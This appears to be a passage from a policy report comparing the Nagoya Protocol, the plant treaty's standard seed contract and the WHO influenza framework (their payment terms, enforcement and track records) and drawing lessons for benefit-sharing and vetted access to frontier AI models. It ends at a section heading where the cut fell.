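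Government delegates meeting in Nairobi adopted a recommendation on the review in August, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The draft recommendation urged countries to get their checkpoints working. The review then went on the agenda for the parties' meeting of 19–30 October.

### Why the returns are low

One explanation is that user countries have little incentive to send communiqués, because they pay for the checks while the benefits go abroad. Communiqués are how a provider is supposed to learn who is working with its resources, and it can't claim a royalty on a product it doesn't know about. The United States, home to many of the largest drug and biotechnology companies, has not joined the Protocol and so has no duty to check.

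Van Vooren and Gevrenova reject the idea that companies are avoiding payment. In their experience, multinationals spend far more on complying with ABS laws than on benefits. They estimate that a single large company spends several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year on compliance, and more than $10 million in a few cases. If that is right, one or two companies can spend more on compliance than all provider countries together receive in benefits.

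These explanations are compatible. Companies that hire a law firm to help them comply are unlikely to be the worst offenders, so a lawyer's clients are weak evidence of how other companies behave. The compliance costs are still believable, because more than 100 countries have their own ABS laws. Law firms such as Covington presumably receive part of that spending.

Most of the permits issued so far were for non-commercial research, which rarely leads to a product, so better enforcement would not have produced large sums from them. Only 12 parties reported receiving royalties, licence fees or milestone payments (sums due when a project reaches an agreed stage) for genetic resources. Access fees and other upfront payments were more common.

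Costa Rica's experience suggests that the choice of industry also matters. Its early deals, in the 1990s, were with drug companies and brought in little. In the past decade it has turned to cosmetics, plant-based medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner.

### Delays to research

Influenza is the best-known example of delay. The viruses change constantly, and the WHO recommends strains for seasonal vaccines twice a year, so manufacturers need recent samples. Since 2018, vaccine makers have reported waiting between three weeks and nine months for seasonal influenza samples, according to IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation. A nine-month wait could cause a manufacturer to miss a selection round. IFPMA says similar obstacles arose with Zika, mpox and Ebola. However, its figures do not separate delays caused by ABS negotiations from those with other causes,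 such as shipping.

Berman and Van Vooren (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing*, report that some researchers work around the rules by avoiding countries with burdensome ABS laws, while others wait for an infected traveller to carry the virus to a country that has none. In the second case, the country where the outbreak began may receive nothing. Berman and Van Vooren argue that these workarounds have made vaccines worse, because some contain less suitable strains and some vaccines against several variants do not represent all regions.

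This evidence comes largely from people and groups with ties to the drug industry. Van Vooren advises drug companies, IFPMA represents them, and the article cites a Covington study of pathogen sharing that IFPMA paid for. Delays are plausible, because a country that expects something in return has a reason to keep a sample until the contract is signed. But the size of the effect on vaccines remains uncertain.

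Governments describe less dramatic cases in their national reports. Côte d'Ivoire received requests to put earlier access on a legal footing, mostly from institutions that hold collections of genetic material. It had not yet passed the law it needed to process them, so institutions that were trying to comply had no procedure to follow.

Some countries have created faster routes to access. Malaysia lets non-commercial researchers sign a declaration instead of negotiating a full benefit-sharing agreement. In a health emergency, Spain can authorise access immediately and leave the terms to be agreed within the following six months. If the parties fail to agree by then, the user must hand over the net profits it has made in the meantime.

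EU users may likewise start work at once on a virus that is causing an international health emergency. They must complete the paperwork within three months of starting, or within one month of the emergency's end if that comes sooner. Until they reach an agreement with the provider country, they may not claim exclusive rights over anything they develop from the virus. These exceptions keep the duty to share benefits but postpone the negotiation so that it doesn't delay research.

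### Benefits other than money

Fifty-nine parties reported non-monetary benefits from their genetic resources, about twice the number that reported monetary benefits. The most common was access to information and research results, which is also the easiest to exaggerate, since many researchers would have published their results anyway. Training is more clearly an additional benefit. Malawian researchers learned genomic analysis in laboratories at home and abroad, and partner institutions funded several doctoral students.

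Ethiopia reported only $71,022 in payments. But an agreement there on Osyris, a type of sandalwood, created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity supply that gives one village pumped water around the clock. Once the tree had a commercial value, people set up nurseries to return it to the rangelands. This is how ABS was meant to support conservation. The $54 million total leaves out most of these benefits.

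It is hard to say how typical the Ethiopian case is. Seventy-three parties said the Protocol had contributed to conservation or sustainable use, but they were assessing themselves, and more than half answered "to some extent". The official review recommended that countries document the quality and value of non-monetary benefits, which few do.

### Indigenous peoples' consent

The Protocol requires countries to take measures to obtain the consent or approval of Indigenous and local communities for access to genetic resources over which they have an established right, and for the use of their traditional knowledge about such resources. Domestic law determines what these rights are, so a community whose government does not recognise its claim to a plant may have no say over who takes it.

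Many more countries now have formal rules on community consent. Among the parties that recognise a community's right to grant access to genetic resources, the share with such rules rose from 47% in 2018 to 87% in 2026. Countries differ in who negotiates the contract. In Côte d'Ivoire, communities negotiate it themselves, while in Ethiopia the national authority negotiates after the community has consented. Costa Rica has not yet approved its measures because it lacks the money to consult Indigenous peoples in 24 territories.

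Few communities have received payments. Ten parties reported money from traditional knowledge, and only about 3% of certificates cover such knowledge. Bhutan received $35,539 and paid $29,096 of it directly to the community groups that had provided the resources and knowledge. South African communities gained skills that may last longer than payments. They learned to negotiate and draft contracts while working on a 2019 agreement over rooibos, a plant used for tea, and later used that experience in agreements on two other plants, buchu and honeybush.

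IIFB welcomed the review but was concerned that progress on traditional knowledge and Indigenous peoples had been only moderate. It asked governments to involve communities fully in writing step-by-step access procedures. A community's right to consent is weaker if the community first sees the procedure when an applicant arrives.

### Bargaining case by case

If every provider country negotiates separately with every user, 100 countries and 1,000 users could need up to 100,000 contracts. If they all accepted one common contract, each would accept it once, for a total of 1,100 acceptances. No real user wants material from every country, but a single product can draw on many sources. Berman and Van Vooren cite a case study in which the design of one COVID-19 vaccine used more than 250 genetic sequences.

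Each negotiation also takes legal work and officials' time, whatever the resource turns out to be worth. A large company can manage this for a possible drug, but a doctoral student who hopes to publish a paper usually can't. The procedure therefore most burdens the small research projects that make up most of the demand.

The parties must also agree on a price before anyone knows what the resource is worth. A provider may ask for too little and receive only a small share of the earnings from a successful drug, or ask for too much and get no deal. Peru set the rate for traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales. Users thought this was too high, which may be one reason Peru has had difficulty reaching agreements.

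Frontier AI has a handful of providers and many potential users. Ordinary customers accept a company's standard terms, but case-by-case bargaining becomes a problem with vetted access, especially if each government wants its own conditions. A hundred governments and five developers could end up with 500 separate agreements, and small states would have little bargaining power in any of them. A common contract could settle the price, permitted uses and benefits in advance. The developer or a public authority would then only have to decide whether to trust a particular applicant with a particular capability.

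## How does the plant treaty's standard contract work?

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture replaces case-by-case bargaining with a common pool of seeds and one fixed contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement (SMTA). Governments adopted the treaty in 2001 under the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), and it came into force in 2004. Anyone who accepts the SMTA can get seeds from the pool. Gene banks and breeding programmes have sent out more than 7 million samples under the contract, but the companies that use them have paid very little into the treaty's fund.

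### What is in the pool

Because plant breeders cross varieties from many places, a modern wheat can have ancestors from dozens of countries. Separate deals would therefore be especially cumbersome. Kent Nnadozie, the treaty's secretary, points out that no country has all the crop diversity its farming needs.

The treaty covers only a list of 35 crop genera (groups of related species) and 29 forage species, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). Samples of these crops belong in the pool if they are in the public domain and a member government manages and controls them. International research centres have added their collections by agreement, and companies and individuals may add theirs. The seeds stay in the gene banks that store them.

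According to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025), holders had listed about 2.6 million samples as available by 2025, more than double the number in 2013. The United States, Canada, Australia and CGIAR, a network of international research centres, hold about two-thirds of them. Rich countries and publicly funded institutes therefore supply most of the pool, although much of the material originally came from farmers in poorer countries.

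Many members contribute little. India had listed fewer than 10% of its stored samples and France about 12%, while Argentina, Chile, Morocco and Türkiye had listed none. Some countries may not have reported what they have, or may store many crops that aren't on the treaty's list. But breeders can use the pool even if their country has listed nothing.

### The terms

Suppose a seed company wants an old wheat variety that resists a fungal disease. The gene bank must supply it quickly, free or for no more than the minimal cost, with the basic data it has on the sample. The company can accept the contract by signing it, by clicking on a website, or by taking and using a packet with the terms inside. FAO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*, which governments approved in 2006, sets the same terms for a multinational and a village seed project.

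The company may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. The contract rules out chemical, pharmaceutical and other non-food, non-feed industrial uses. The gene bank doesn't guarantee that the seed is safe, healthy or correctly labelled, and the company is fully responsible for following its own country's quarantine and biosafety rules.

The company may not claim intellectual property that limits others' access to the seed, or to its genetic parts, "in the form received". It therefore can't patent the old variety and stop the gene bank from giving it to a competitor, but it can seek rights over a new variety that it breeds from the old one. The wording leaves room for dispute about patents on a gene isolated from the seed, because the gene is no longer in the form received.

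If the company passes the original seed to someone else, it must do so under a new SMTA, so successive transfers form a chain of identical contracts. It must also notify the treaty's Governing Body, the assembly of member governments. Once it has done both, it has no further responsibility for what the new recipient does. The same rules apply to unfinished breeding lines, except that the company may decide whether to share them and may charge for them. It must also identify the pooled seed from which it bred them.

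Gene banks periodically report their contracts to the Governing Body, but they don't have to track individual samples. Recipients must share their non-confidential research results through the treaty's information system. If they store the seed, they must also make it available to others on the same terms.

A gene bank has little reason to sue a company that fails to pay, because the money would go to a common fund. The contract therefore names a third-party beneficiary, a body that didn't sign the contract but has rights under it. Governments invited FAO to take this role on behalf of the treaty's members. It can demand information and samples from both sides, and start a dispute if it suspects a breach. Under the Nagoya Protocol, by contrast, a provider usually has to pursue a foreign company itself.

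The parties first try to settle a dispute by negotiation. They may then try mediation, and any party can take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration. If they can't agree on an arbitration body, the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce apply. The arbitrators apply general principles of law and the treaty's provisions, so neither side has to accept the other's national law. The contract remains in force for as long as the treaty does.

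### How much a company owes

Under the standard option, a company owes money if it sells a new variety containing pooled material and restricts others from using that variety for research and breeding. The restriction may be legal, such as a patent; contractual, such as a condition of sale that forbids breeding; or technological. The payment applies to sales of seed and other planting material, but not to grain sold for food.

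The rate is 1.1% of sales less 30%. For annual sales of *S*, the payment is:

0.011 × (*S* − 0.30*S*) = 0.0077*S*

If the company sells $10 million of restricted wheat seed in a year, the contract reduces that figure to $7 million, and the company owes 1.1% of the reduced amount, or $77,000. The company must report its sales and pay within 60 days of the end of the year. It pays only once for each product, even if it bred the variety from several pooled samples received under different contracts.

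The company owes nothing if anyone may use the new variety for further research and breeding, though the contract encourages a voluntary payment. Many varieties qualify for this exemption because plant variety protection, a form of intellectual property, generally lets other breeders use a protected variety to create their own. Patents are more likely to block such use.

A company can instead choose to pay 0.5% of all its seed sales in the same crop, including sales of varieties that contain no pooled material and varieties that are open to other breeders. In return, it no longer owes the standard payment on that crop. The choice lasts ten years, after which the company can leave or continue for five years at a time.

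The following examples compare the two options for a company that sells wheat seed:

| Annual wheat seed sales | Standard option | Crop-wide option |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10 million, all restricted varieties with pooled material | $77,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 million as above, plus $20 million of other wheat seed | $77,000 | $150,000 |
| $10 million, all open varieties | $0 | $50,000 |

The crop-wide option is cheaper only if restricted varieties with pooled material make up more than about 65% of the company's sales in that crop (0.5 divided by 0.77). Most companies can't know whether they will reach that share when they order a few samples, because they haven't bred anything from them yet. The crop-wide option also removes the reward for openness, because the company pays the same rate on open and restricted varieties.

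### Millions of samples, little money

By August 2025, FAO had recorded 116,763 contracts, an average of 17 a day since 2007. Providers in 69 countries had sent material to recipients in 189. About 10,400 of the contracts were with recipients in countries outside the treaty, so access does not require membership. The total number of contracts is more than 18 times the number of certificates published under the Nagoya Protocol. The two counts measure different things, but the gap suggests that a fixed contract makes routine exchange much easier.

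A few international institutions sent about 87% of the samples in this exchange. CGIAR alone sent about 6 million, and around 80% of them went to Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Near East, so breeders in poorer regions have received a large benefit in kind. Wheat, rice and maize account for 69% of all the samples. A system built around these institutions might not work as well if private companies held the seeds and had commercial reasons not to share them.

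User payments go to the Benefit-sharing Fund, which finances projects on crop diversity in developing countries. At the Governing Body's meeting in Lima in November 2025, Spain, speaking for the European group, said that only 2% of contributions to the fund were mandatory payments by users. Most of the rest has come from voluntary donations, mainly by governments. The fund's latest round approved 28 projects worth $11 million. If the same 2% share applied to that round, mandatory payments would have covered about $220,000 of it.

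Companies haven't made up the difference voluntarily. A draft resolution in Lima noted that the private sector had made no voluntary contributions to the fund in 2024–2025, but delegates deleted that paragraph at the United States' request, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They also considered fundraising targets in the ranges of $6–8 million and $8–12 million but failed to agree on a target.

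Slow breeding accounts for part of the shortfall. Breeders commonly need around ten years to develop a new variety, and may need longer if they start from an old or wild plant with many unwanted traits. The first contracts date from 2007, so few payments could have been due before the late 2010s. By 2025, breeders had had the earliest samples for 18 years, so slow breeding was a weaker explanation.

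### Legal ways to avoid payment

Companies can avoid the standard payment without breaking the contract. The simplest way is to leave their varieties open to other breeders, as the treaty's drafters intended. A company can also breed from its own collection, from competitors' varieties on the market, or from a gene bank outside the treaty. Russia, for example, isn't a member and stores about 200,000 samples.

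The chain of contracts can also end with the sale of a finished variety. The SMTA requires a recipient to pass on its terms with the original seed and with unfinished breeding lines, but not with a finished variety sold on the open market. A second company could buy such a variety, breed a new one from it and patent the result without ever accepting an SMTA, even though the old wheat might have supplied the most valuable trait. In some cases, a company can also avoid the contract by working from genetic sequence data instead of ordering the seed.

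Enforcement relies heavily on companies reporting their own sales. FAO can demand information only if it has reason to suspect a breach, and gene banks don't track individual samples. Morocco proposed in Lima that the treaty's secretariat collect the information providers submit about their contracts and give it confidentially to the Governing Body. Canada objected, and delegates removed the clause. Governments also agreed on a paragraph about improving the treaty's database only after leaving out all references to individual providers and recipients.

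### The subscription proposal

Governments began work on a reform in 2013, mainly to raise more money from users. One proposal was a subscription, in which a company would make regular payments based on its seed sales in return for access to the pool, whether or not a variety contained pooled material. Nobody would have to trace a gene through ten years of breeding, and payments could start before any new variety reached the market.

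A subscription also has drawbacks for users. A small company that needs five samples may not want to pay for access to millions, and a large one may decide that its own collection is good enough. Some developed countries therefore wanted to keep payment per product, which negotiators call "single access", as an alternative, arguing that a choice would attract more users. But companies that expected to owe nothing on their products would have good reason to choose single access, leaving the fund with much the same problem as before. Most governments preferred a subscription-only system.

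They also disagreed about the price, and some regions proposed rates ten times as high as others did. Two other disputes became tied to the payment terms. Developed countries wanted more crops in the pool, while many developing countries were reluctant to expand a system that had produced so little money. Developing countries also wanted mandatory payments for the use of sequence data, which some developed countries considered outside the treaty.

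The talks collapsed in 2019 and resumed in 2022. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025) quoted a comparison of the negotiations to a marathon with the stadium coming into view. By then the working group had settled many technical points, but FAO recorded the group's principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so governments couldn't adopt the uncontroversial parts first.

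### The failure in Lima

The Governing Body met in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025. On the final evening its chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed that governments adopt a revised SMTA at once, then settle the payment rates and thresholds and finish expanding the crop list at their next meeting. An advisory group would study payments for sequence data. The revised contract largely kept the single-access option.

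The United States, Switzerland and several other developed countries supported the proposal. India, speaking for Asian developing countries and the Latin American and Near Eastern groups, opposed the revised contract, as did Uganda on behalf of Africa. They objected to its substance and to its late release, in English only, after closed-door negotiations. In *Seed Treaty*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) wrote that the proposal clearly favoured developed countries.

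That judgement comes from an organisation that had taken a side, but the terms partly support it. Developing countries would have accepted a new contract before knowing what users would pay, and it didn't include mandatory payments for sequence data. The existing contract had produced little of the promised money in 18 years. In its favour, the proposal would have kept the negotiations going, and the United States said it had no mandate to continue them if governments didn't adopt the contract.

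The Governing Body reached no consensus. It took note of Kopše's proposal in the meeting report, but this does not change the contract, so the terms approved in 2006 still apply.

FAO announced in June 2026 that Ukraine would become the treaty's 156th member, and the committee preparing the next session met in Rome in September. Neither step changed what companies owe. In an essay after the Lima meeting, Nnadozie argued that people should judge international cooperation by what keeps working once a meeting is over. The exchange of seeds easily meets that standard, but his essay gives no figure for payments by companies.

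### Two features that matter for AI

The standard option charges companies for keeping their improvements closed. An AI agreement could likewise charge a developer that builds on a frontier model and keeps the result to itself, and charge less or nothing if others may use it. But the plant treaty's rate is probably too low to change many decisions. Leaving other costs aside, a company that restricts a variety recovers the 0.77% payment if exclusivity raises its sales by 0.8%.

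Other breeders can use an open wheat variety without endangering anyone, but an open-weight model could help people attack computer systems. An AI agreement that copied the plant rule unchanged would reward users for publishing models that the owner had kept closed for safety reasons. An AI agreement could instead offer the discount for sharing less dangerous results, such as safety tests or data in neglected languages.

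The plant treaty also separates access from payment. A recipient gets the seed before anyone knows whether it has commercial value, and a university that never sells a variety owes nothing. Payments go to the common fund, not to the gene bank, so the gene bank has no financial reason to prefer a rich applicant. A similar arrangement for AI would let a public hospital or a small laboratory use a model without first offering the model's owner money or data.

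Public money supports most of the gene banks that send out seeds, and a packet of wheat costs little to post. A company that hosts a frontier model, however, has to pay for computing power every time someone uses it. Free or cheap access would therefore need a subsidy from the company, a government or a common fund. The plant treaty's record suggests that payments from successful products would come too late and be too small to fund it.

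The SMTA also does not require a check on whether the recipient can be trusted. Recipients only have to give their name and contact details and accept the terms, which is reasonable for wheat seed. Vetted access to a frontier model would need a security check as well, but that check could remain separate from the applicant's ability to pay.

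## How does the WHO influenza framework trade samples for vaccines?

Under the PIP Framework, countries send the WHO samples of influenza viruses that could start a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive these viruses promise the WHO part of the vaccine they produce in the next influenza pandemic. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also pay an annual contribution, which has raised about $350 million since 2012. The money has arrived reliably, but nobody knows whether vaccine makers would deliver the promised vaccine, because there has been no influenza pandemic since governments adopted the Framework in 2011.

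### Indonesia's refusal

The WHO's influenza network started monitoring the disease in 1952 and grew to more than 100 laboratories, which exchange samples to track seasonal influenza and spot new strains. The WHO uses the results to advise vaccine makers. For half a century the network had no formal agreement on sharing. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, points out that the samples had little value to the countries that sent them, while the monitoring was very valuable to the world.

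That changed for Indonesia in 2006. Human infections with H5N1, a bird flu virus, rose from 19 in 2005 to 55 in 2006, and the share of patients who died rose from 63% to 80%. In 18% of cases it was unclear whether the patient had been in contact with sick or dead poultry, so the virus might have begun to spread between people. Indonesia now looked like the probable starting point of the next pandemic, which made the virus something its government could bargain with.

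The WHO had been passing Indonesian influenza strains to drug companies, which used them to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In December 2006 the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that Indonesia would stop sharing samples until it could count on fairer access to vaccines and antiviral drugs. Her government cited the Convention on Biological Diversity and claimed the viruses as Indonesian genetic resources.

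The American writers Richard Holbrooke and Laurie Garrett, who appear to have coined the term "viral sovereignty" for this claim, called the refusal "morally reprehensible". The US government argued that withholding influenza viruses would violate the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease. Rourke rejects this legal argument because the regulations entered into force only in June 2007, six months after Supari's announcement, and do not require countries to share samples.

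Other countries had also held viruses back before Indonesia did. Japanese scientists complained in 2004 of delays in getting influenza samples from South Korea, and China resumed sharing in 2006 after a pause. In its 2005 guidance, the WHO had promised that laboratories would not pass samples outside the network without the permission of the country of origin. Indonesia could therefore appeal to an existing commitment when it objected to the transfers to drug companies, although it was the first country to base its case on the 1992 Convention.

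The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member governments meet, adopted its first resolution on the dispute in May 2007, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on pathogens. After four years of negotiation, the Assembly adopted the Framework on 24 May 2011. The Framework puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". It also recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, the principle Indonesia had argued for.

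Rourke thinks this concession made future refusals more likely. A government can get the most for a virus when the rest of the world most urgently needs it, and nothing in the Framework would stop another country from refusing to share samples, as Indonesia did. The Framework is a resolution that does not bind governments, and only the contracts made under it are legally binding.

### The contract among laboratories

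Suppose a hospital finds a patient with a new strain of H5N1. The country's national influenza centre should quickly send a sample to a more advanced laboratory of the country's choice within the network. The first of the Framework's two standard material transfer agreements, SMTA 1, covers this shipment and any later ones within the network. Laboratories accept SMTA 1 when they accept their role in the network, so nobody has to negotiate or sign anything when a dangerous virus appears.

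Under the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), a country that sends a virus sample thereby agrees that other laboratories in the network may have it on the same terms. The country also agrees that outsiders may have it if they have signed the second contract, SMTA 2, with the WHO.

SMTA 1 deals with several of Indonesia's complaints. Laboratories that receive a sample must actively try to involve scientists from the country of origin in research on it and in writing the resulting papers. They must credit the laboratories that supplied it. Neither side should seek intellectual property rights on the material itself. Each laboratory must record its shipments in a tracking system that the public can consult online.

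If two laboratories have a dispute, they first negotiate, and either can then ask the WHO's Director-General to recommend a solution. The Director-General can suspend or revoke a laboratory's place in the network for a serious breach. A laboratory that loses its place no longer receives samples as a member, so the WHO has some power over the laboratories without a court.

The network's laboratories also turn the wild viruses that countries send into candidate vaccine viruses. These are modified strains that manufacturers can use to make vaccine, often because they grow better in eggs or cells. The laboratories supply them on request to all manufacturers, without preference. A vaccine maker that wanted to avoid the WHO would therefore have to find a sample and replace the laboratories' work.

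The contracts cover patient specimens, viruses, candidate vaccine viruses and some genetic material taken from them. They exclude seasonal influenza and all other diseases, and they require no payment for genetic sequence data.

### What outsiders owe

SMTA 2 is a contract between the WHO and a recipient outside the network, such as a drug company or a university. A maker of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two of these six commitments:

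- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it;
- reserve at least 10% of that production for the WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses;
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms, including affordable royalties;
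- license its technology royalty-free to those manufacturers, or to the WHO, which may pass the licence on.

A footnote allows the 10% figures to range from 5% to 20% because "flexibility is important in negotiating with all manufacturers". The model contract gives no number for the antivirals and does not define an affordable price.

Companies that make other relevant products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one commitment. They can grant either type of licence, donate or reserve test kits, strengthen influenza laboratories in developing countries, or transfer technology there. Universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing, which makes sense because they may never sell a product.

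All outside recipients must follow the WHO's guidelines and national safety standards when they handle the viruses. They may pass the viruses only to others that have signed an SMTA with the WHO, although the Director-General can make exceptions. A 2019 amendment, included in the second edition of the Framework, requires companies that use the viruses only indirectly to sign an SMTA as well in some circumstances, but it did not change the percentages.

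Requiring recipients to sign first proved too slow for public health work. The WHO now notifies the recipient with each shipment that it must conclude an SMTA 2 in return for using the virus. The shipment can go ahead while the two sides negotiate. A recipient that does not accept the obligation is supposed to cancel its request.

### A maker of 500 million doses

Suppose a company has signed an SMTA 2 and chosen the first two commitments at the standard rate. If it produces 500 million doses of pandemic vaccine, it must make 100 million available to the WHO, half of them free. Companies have usually committed to less in signed contracts. Adam Strobeyko reviewed the contracts for Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, a briefing from the Geneva Graduate Institute, and found that many manufacturers had agreed to donate 8% of production and reserve 2%.

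| Terms | Donated doses | Doses reserved at affordable prices | Doses left to sell elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard rate: 10% and 10% | 50 million | 50 million | 400 million |
| Bottom of the range: 5% and 5% | 25 million | 25 million | 450 million |
| Common signed terms: 8% and 2% | 40 million | 10 million | 450 million |

The common terms match the lowest total in the range but include more free doses. A reserve of 2% falls below the 5% minimum if the footnote applies to each commitment separately. Strobeyko considers the package arguably consistent with the flexibility the Framework allows.

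The WHO should receive its share as the vaccine comes off the production line. If the company needs 50 weeks to make its 500 million doses, the common terms give the WHO about 1 million doses a week, of which 800,000 are free. This timing matters as much as the percentage, because a company that filled rich countries' orders first could still deliver 10% by the end, but many people would already have caught the virus.

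The number of doses the WHO receives also rises and falls with output. If the factory has problems and makes only 200 million doses, the WHO receives 20 million. Promising a fixed number would have put more of the risk of a shortfall on the company.

The WHO distributes the vaccine according to public health risk and need, so a country gets no extra doses for supplying the virus. This is the right way to use scarce vaccine, but it weakens the exchange, as Eccleston-Turner and Rourke argue. A country can receive vaccine without ever sharing a sample if its need is great enough, and sharing promptly does not guarantee it any doses.

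### The annual payment

Influenza vaccine, diagnostic and drug manufacturers that use the network together pay half of its running costs every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, which put the total contribution at roughly $28 million a year. It rose to $33.7 million in 2025.

Companies divide the bill according to their sales of seasonal influenza products. As with the subscription proposed for the plant treaty, nobody needs to establish which virus contributed to which product. Payments could therefore start in 2012, the year after governments adopted the Framework.

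In the briefing by Morich and colleagues, Suerie Moon calculates that companies have paid $355 million since 2012, 97% of what the WHO expected. Users of the plant treaty's seed pool paid its fund only $0.8 million between 2009 and mid-2025. The influenza payments also exceed the $54 million that provider countries have reported under the Nagoya Protocol, although that figure is incomplete.

Moon attributes part of the success to the stable, profitable market for seasonal influenza vaccine. One estimate put that market at $9 billion in 2025, so the whole contribution equals less than 0.4% of sales. Manufacturers also need the network every year to know which strains to put in their vaccines, so refusing to pay is unattractive even though the resolution cannot itself compel a private company to do so. Such a payment would be much harder to collect for diseases that appear rarely and have no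 regular market.

Most of the money goes to countries with weak defences against influenza. The WHO's *Influenza* (2024) lists four areas of work: policy and plans, disease surveillance, community protection, and access to products such as vaccines. The WHO sets aside a small share for the next pandemic and spends a smaller share on running the Framework, which includes negotiating SMTA 2 contracts.

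By 2026 the programme had supported 86 countries. The head of the Egyptian Drug Authority credits it with helping Egypt become the first African country to reach level three for both medicines and vaccines in the WHO's grading of regulators. A capable regulator can approve a new vaccine faster, which could save lives even if the WHO did not supply the vaccine. However, the WHO chose to publish this testimonial, and it does not show how much the average country gained.

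### The promises so far

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, written for the Framework's 2026 anniversary, reports more than 100 signed SMTA 2 contracts. These contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million antiviral treatment courses and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Most of the signatories will not supply any vaccine. An older, undated breakdown in WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostics and 76 with academic and research institutions. Of those 76, 29 had offered a contribution that was not required, usually training. One contract led to a workshop with the University of Siena on laboratory quality and safety for 13 people from 12 countries, including Indonesia.

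The diagnostic kits seem to depend on very few companies, perhaps only one. Strobeyko cites a single contract that reserves 250,000 kits, which equals the WHO's total.

The vaccine figure is more impressive but harder to interpret, because it is a share of an unknown total. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic and the 11% applied to all of them, the WHO would get 440 million, enough to give one dose each to about 5% of the world's people. This could protect health workers and many of the most vulnerable people in poorer countries, but those countries would still need to get most of their vaccine elsewhere.

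The WHO also reports that the contracts secure about four times as much vaccine as was available during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. This presumably refers to the vaccine available to the WHO, since the contracts are unlikely to secure four times the world's supply.

The vaccine promised under the SMTA 2 contracts does not exist yet. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes these commitments as a virtual stockpile, which manufacturers would fill only after a pandemic had begun. The 2011 text also called for a physical stockpile, initially of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine.

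### Would the vaccine arrive?

Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, examined how the Framework and its contracts would work in a pandemic and concluded that they secure access to viruses better than they secure benefits. Under SMTA 1 the virus goes to the WHO, and under SMTA 2 it goes to companies, but SMTA 2 may bring nothing tangible to the countries that supplied the virus.

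The supplying country has no contract with the company, so only the WHO can hold the company to the agreement if it does not deliver. The company can use the virus now, but its main obligation begins with a pandemic that may be decades away. By then the WHO cannot take back the knowledge the company has gained.

Some contracts may excuse the company from supplying vaccine during a pandemic. A force majeure clause frees a party from its obligations when an extraordinary event, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents it from meeting them. According to Strobeyko, Rourke found broad force majeure clauses in contracts with manufacturers, and some of these clauses listed pandemic influenza. A company could then argue that the pandemic had released it from its promise to supply vaccine. An arbitrator might not agree, but even a weak argument could delay deliveries for months.

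Outsiders cannot fully assess this risk because many details are in confidential "term sheets" attached to the contracts. A health ministry relying on the WHO's 11% may be unable to check when a manufacturer could lawfully withhold its share.

The model contract adds to the problem because eight of its 14 numbered articles read "to be agreed by the parties", including those on liability, termination, force majeure and governing law. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke argue that this favours the manufacturers. There are few of them and many potential buyers, so a manufacturer that dislikes the WHO's terms can sell its vaccine to someone else. If the talks fail, the WHO gets no doses from that company.

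The notice that lets shipments go ahead before a company signs further weakens the WHO's position, because a company that already has the virus has less reason to sign quickly. Even so, it was probably right not to delay urgent research over legal negotiations. The Framework also lets the Director-General relax the requirement to record shipments of the pandemic strain during an emergency. This keeps laboratories working but may leave an incomplete list of who received the virus.

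Companies can sometimes avoid SMTA 2. Countries may give a virus directly to a company under a separate deal, as long as they give the same material to the WHO's network as a priority. Once a virus has spread to several countries, a company may also find another supplier with easier terms.

An export ban could prevent a company from delivering vaccine even if it were willing to. The government of the country where the factory stands does not sign SMTA 2, and in a pandemic it might order the company to supply the domestic population first. The company might then have a much stronger force majeure argument than one based on the pandemic alone.

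### The case for the Framework

The WHO's answer to many of these concerns is to negotiate before the emergency. COVID-19, which the Framework did not cover, shows why this matters. In early 2020, the WHO helped form the COVAX Facility to obtain vaccines for developing countries, but COVAX had to compete with rich governments making their own advance deals. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke describe how those governments offered manufacturers favourable terms on price and legal liability in return for priority. As a result, COVAX had fewer doses to distribute in time.

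SMTA 2 contracts give the WHO a claim to part of the production before that competition starts. The WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years and renegotiates them if circumstances have changed. Both the early claim and the reviews help, but a rich government still has an incentive to outbid the WHO, and a company then has an incentive to look for a way out of its contract.

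An expert group reviewed the Framework in 2016. According to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, the reviewers called it an "essential instrument" and found that it had increased confidence in the world's ability to respond to an influenza pandemic. They also recommended formally recognising it as a specialised agreement under the Nagoya Protocol, which would confirm that its rules replace country-by-country bargaining for these viruses.

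People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, likewise called the first five years a "success story" and wanted the WHO to follow the model for other pathogens. This support is some evidence that the Framework does more than serve the drug industry. But both assessments came before anyone had asked a manufacturer to hand over a tenth of its pandemic vaccine, so they are better evidence that the Framework restored trust and funded preparation than that it would deliver vaccines in a pandemic.

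### How standard should the contract be?

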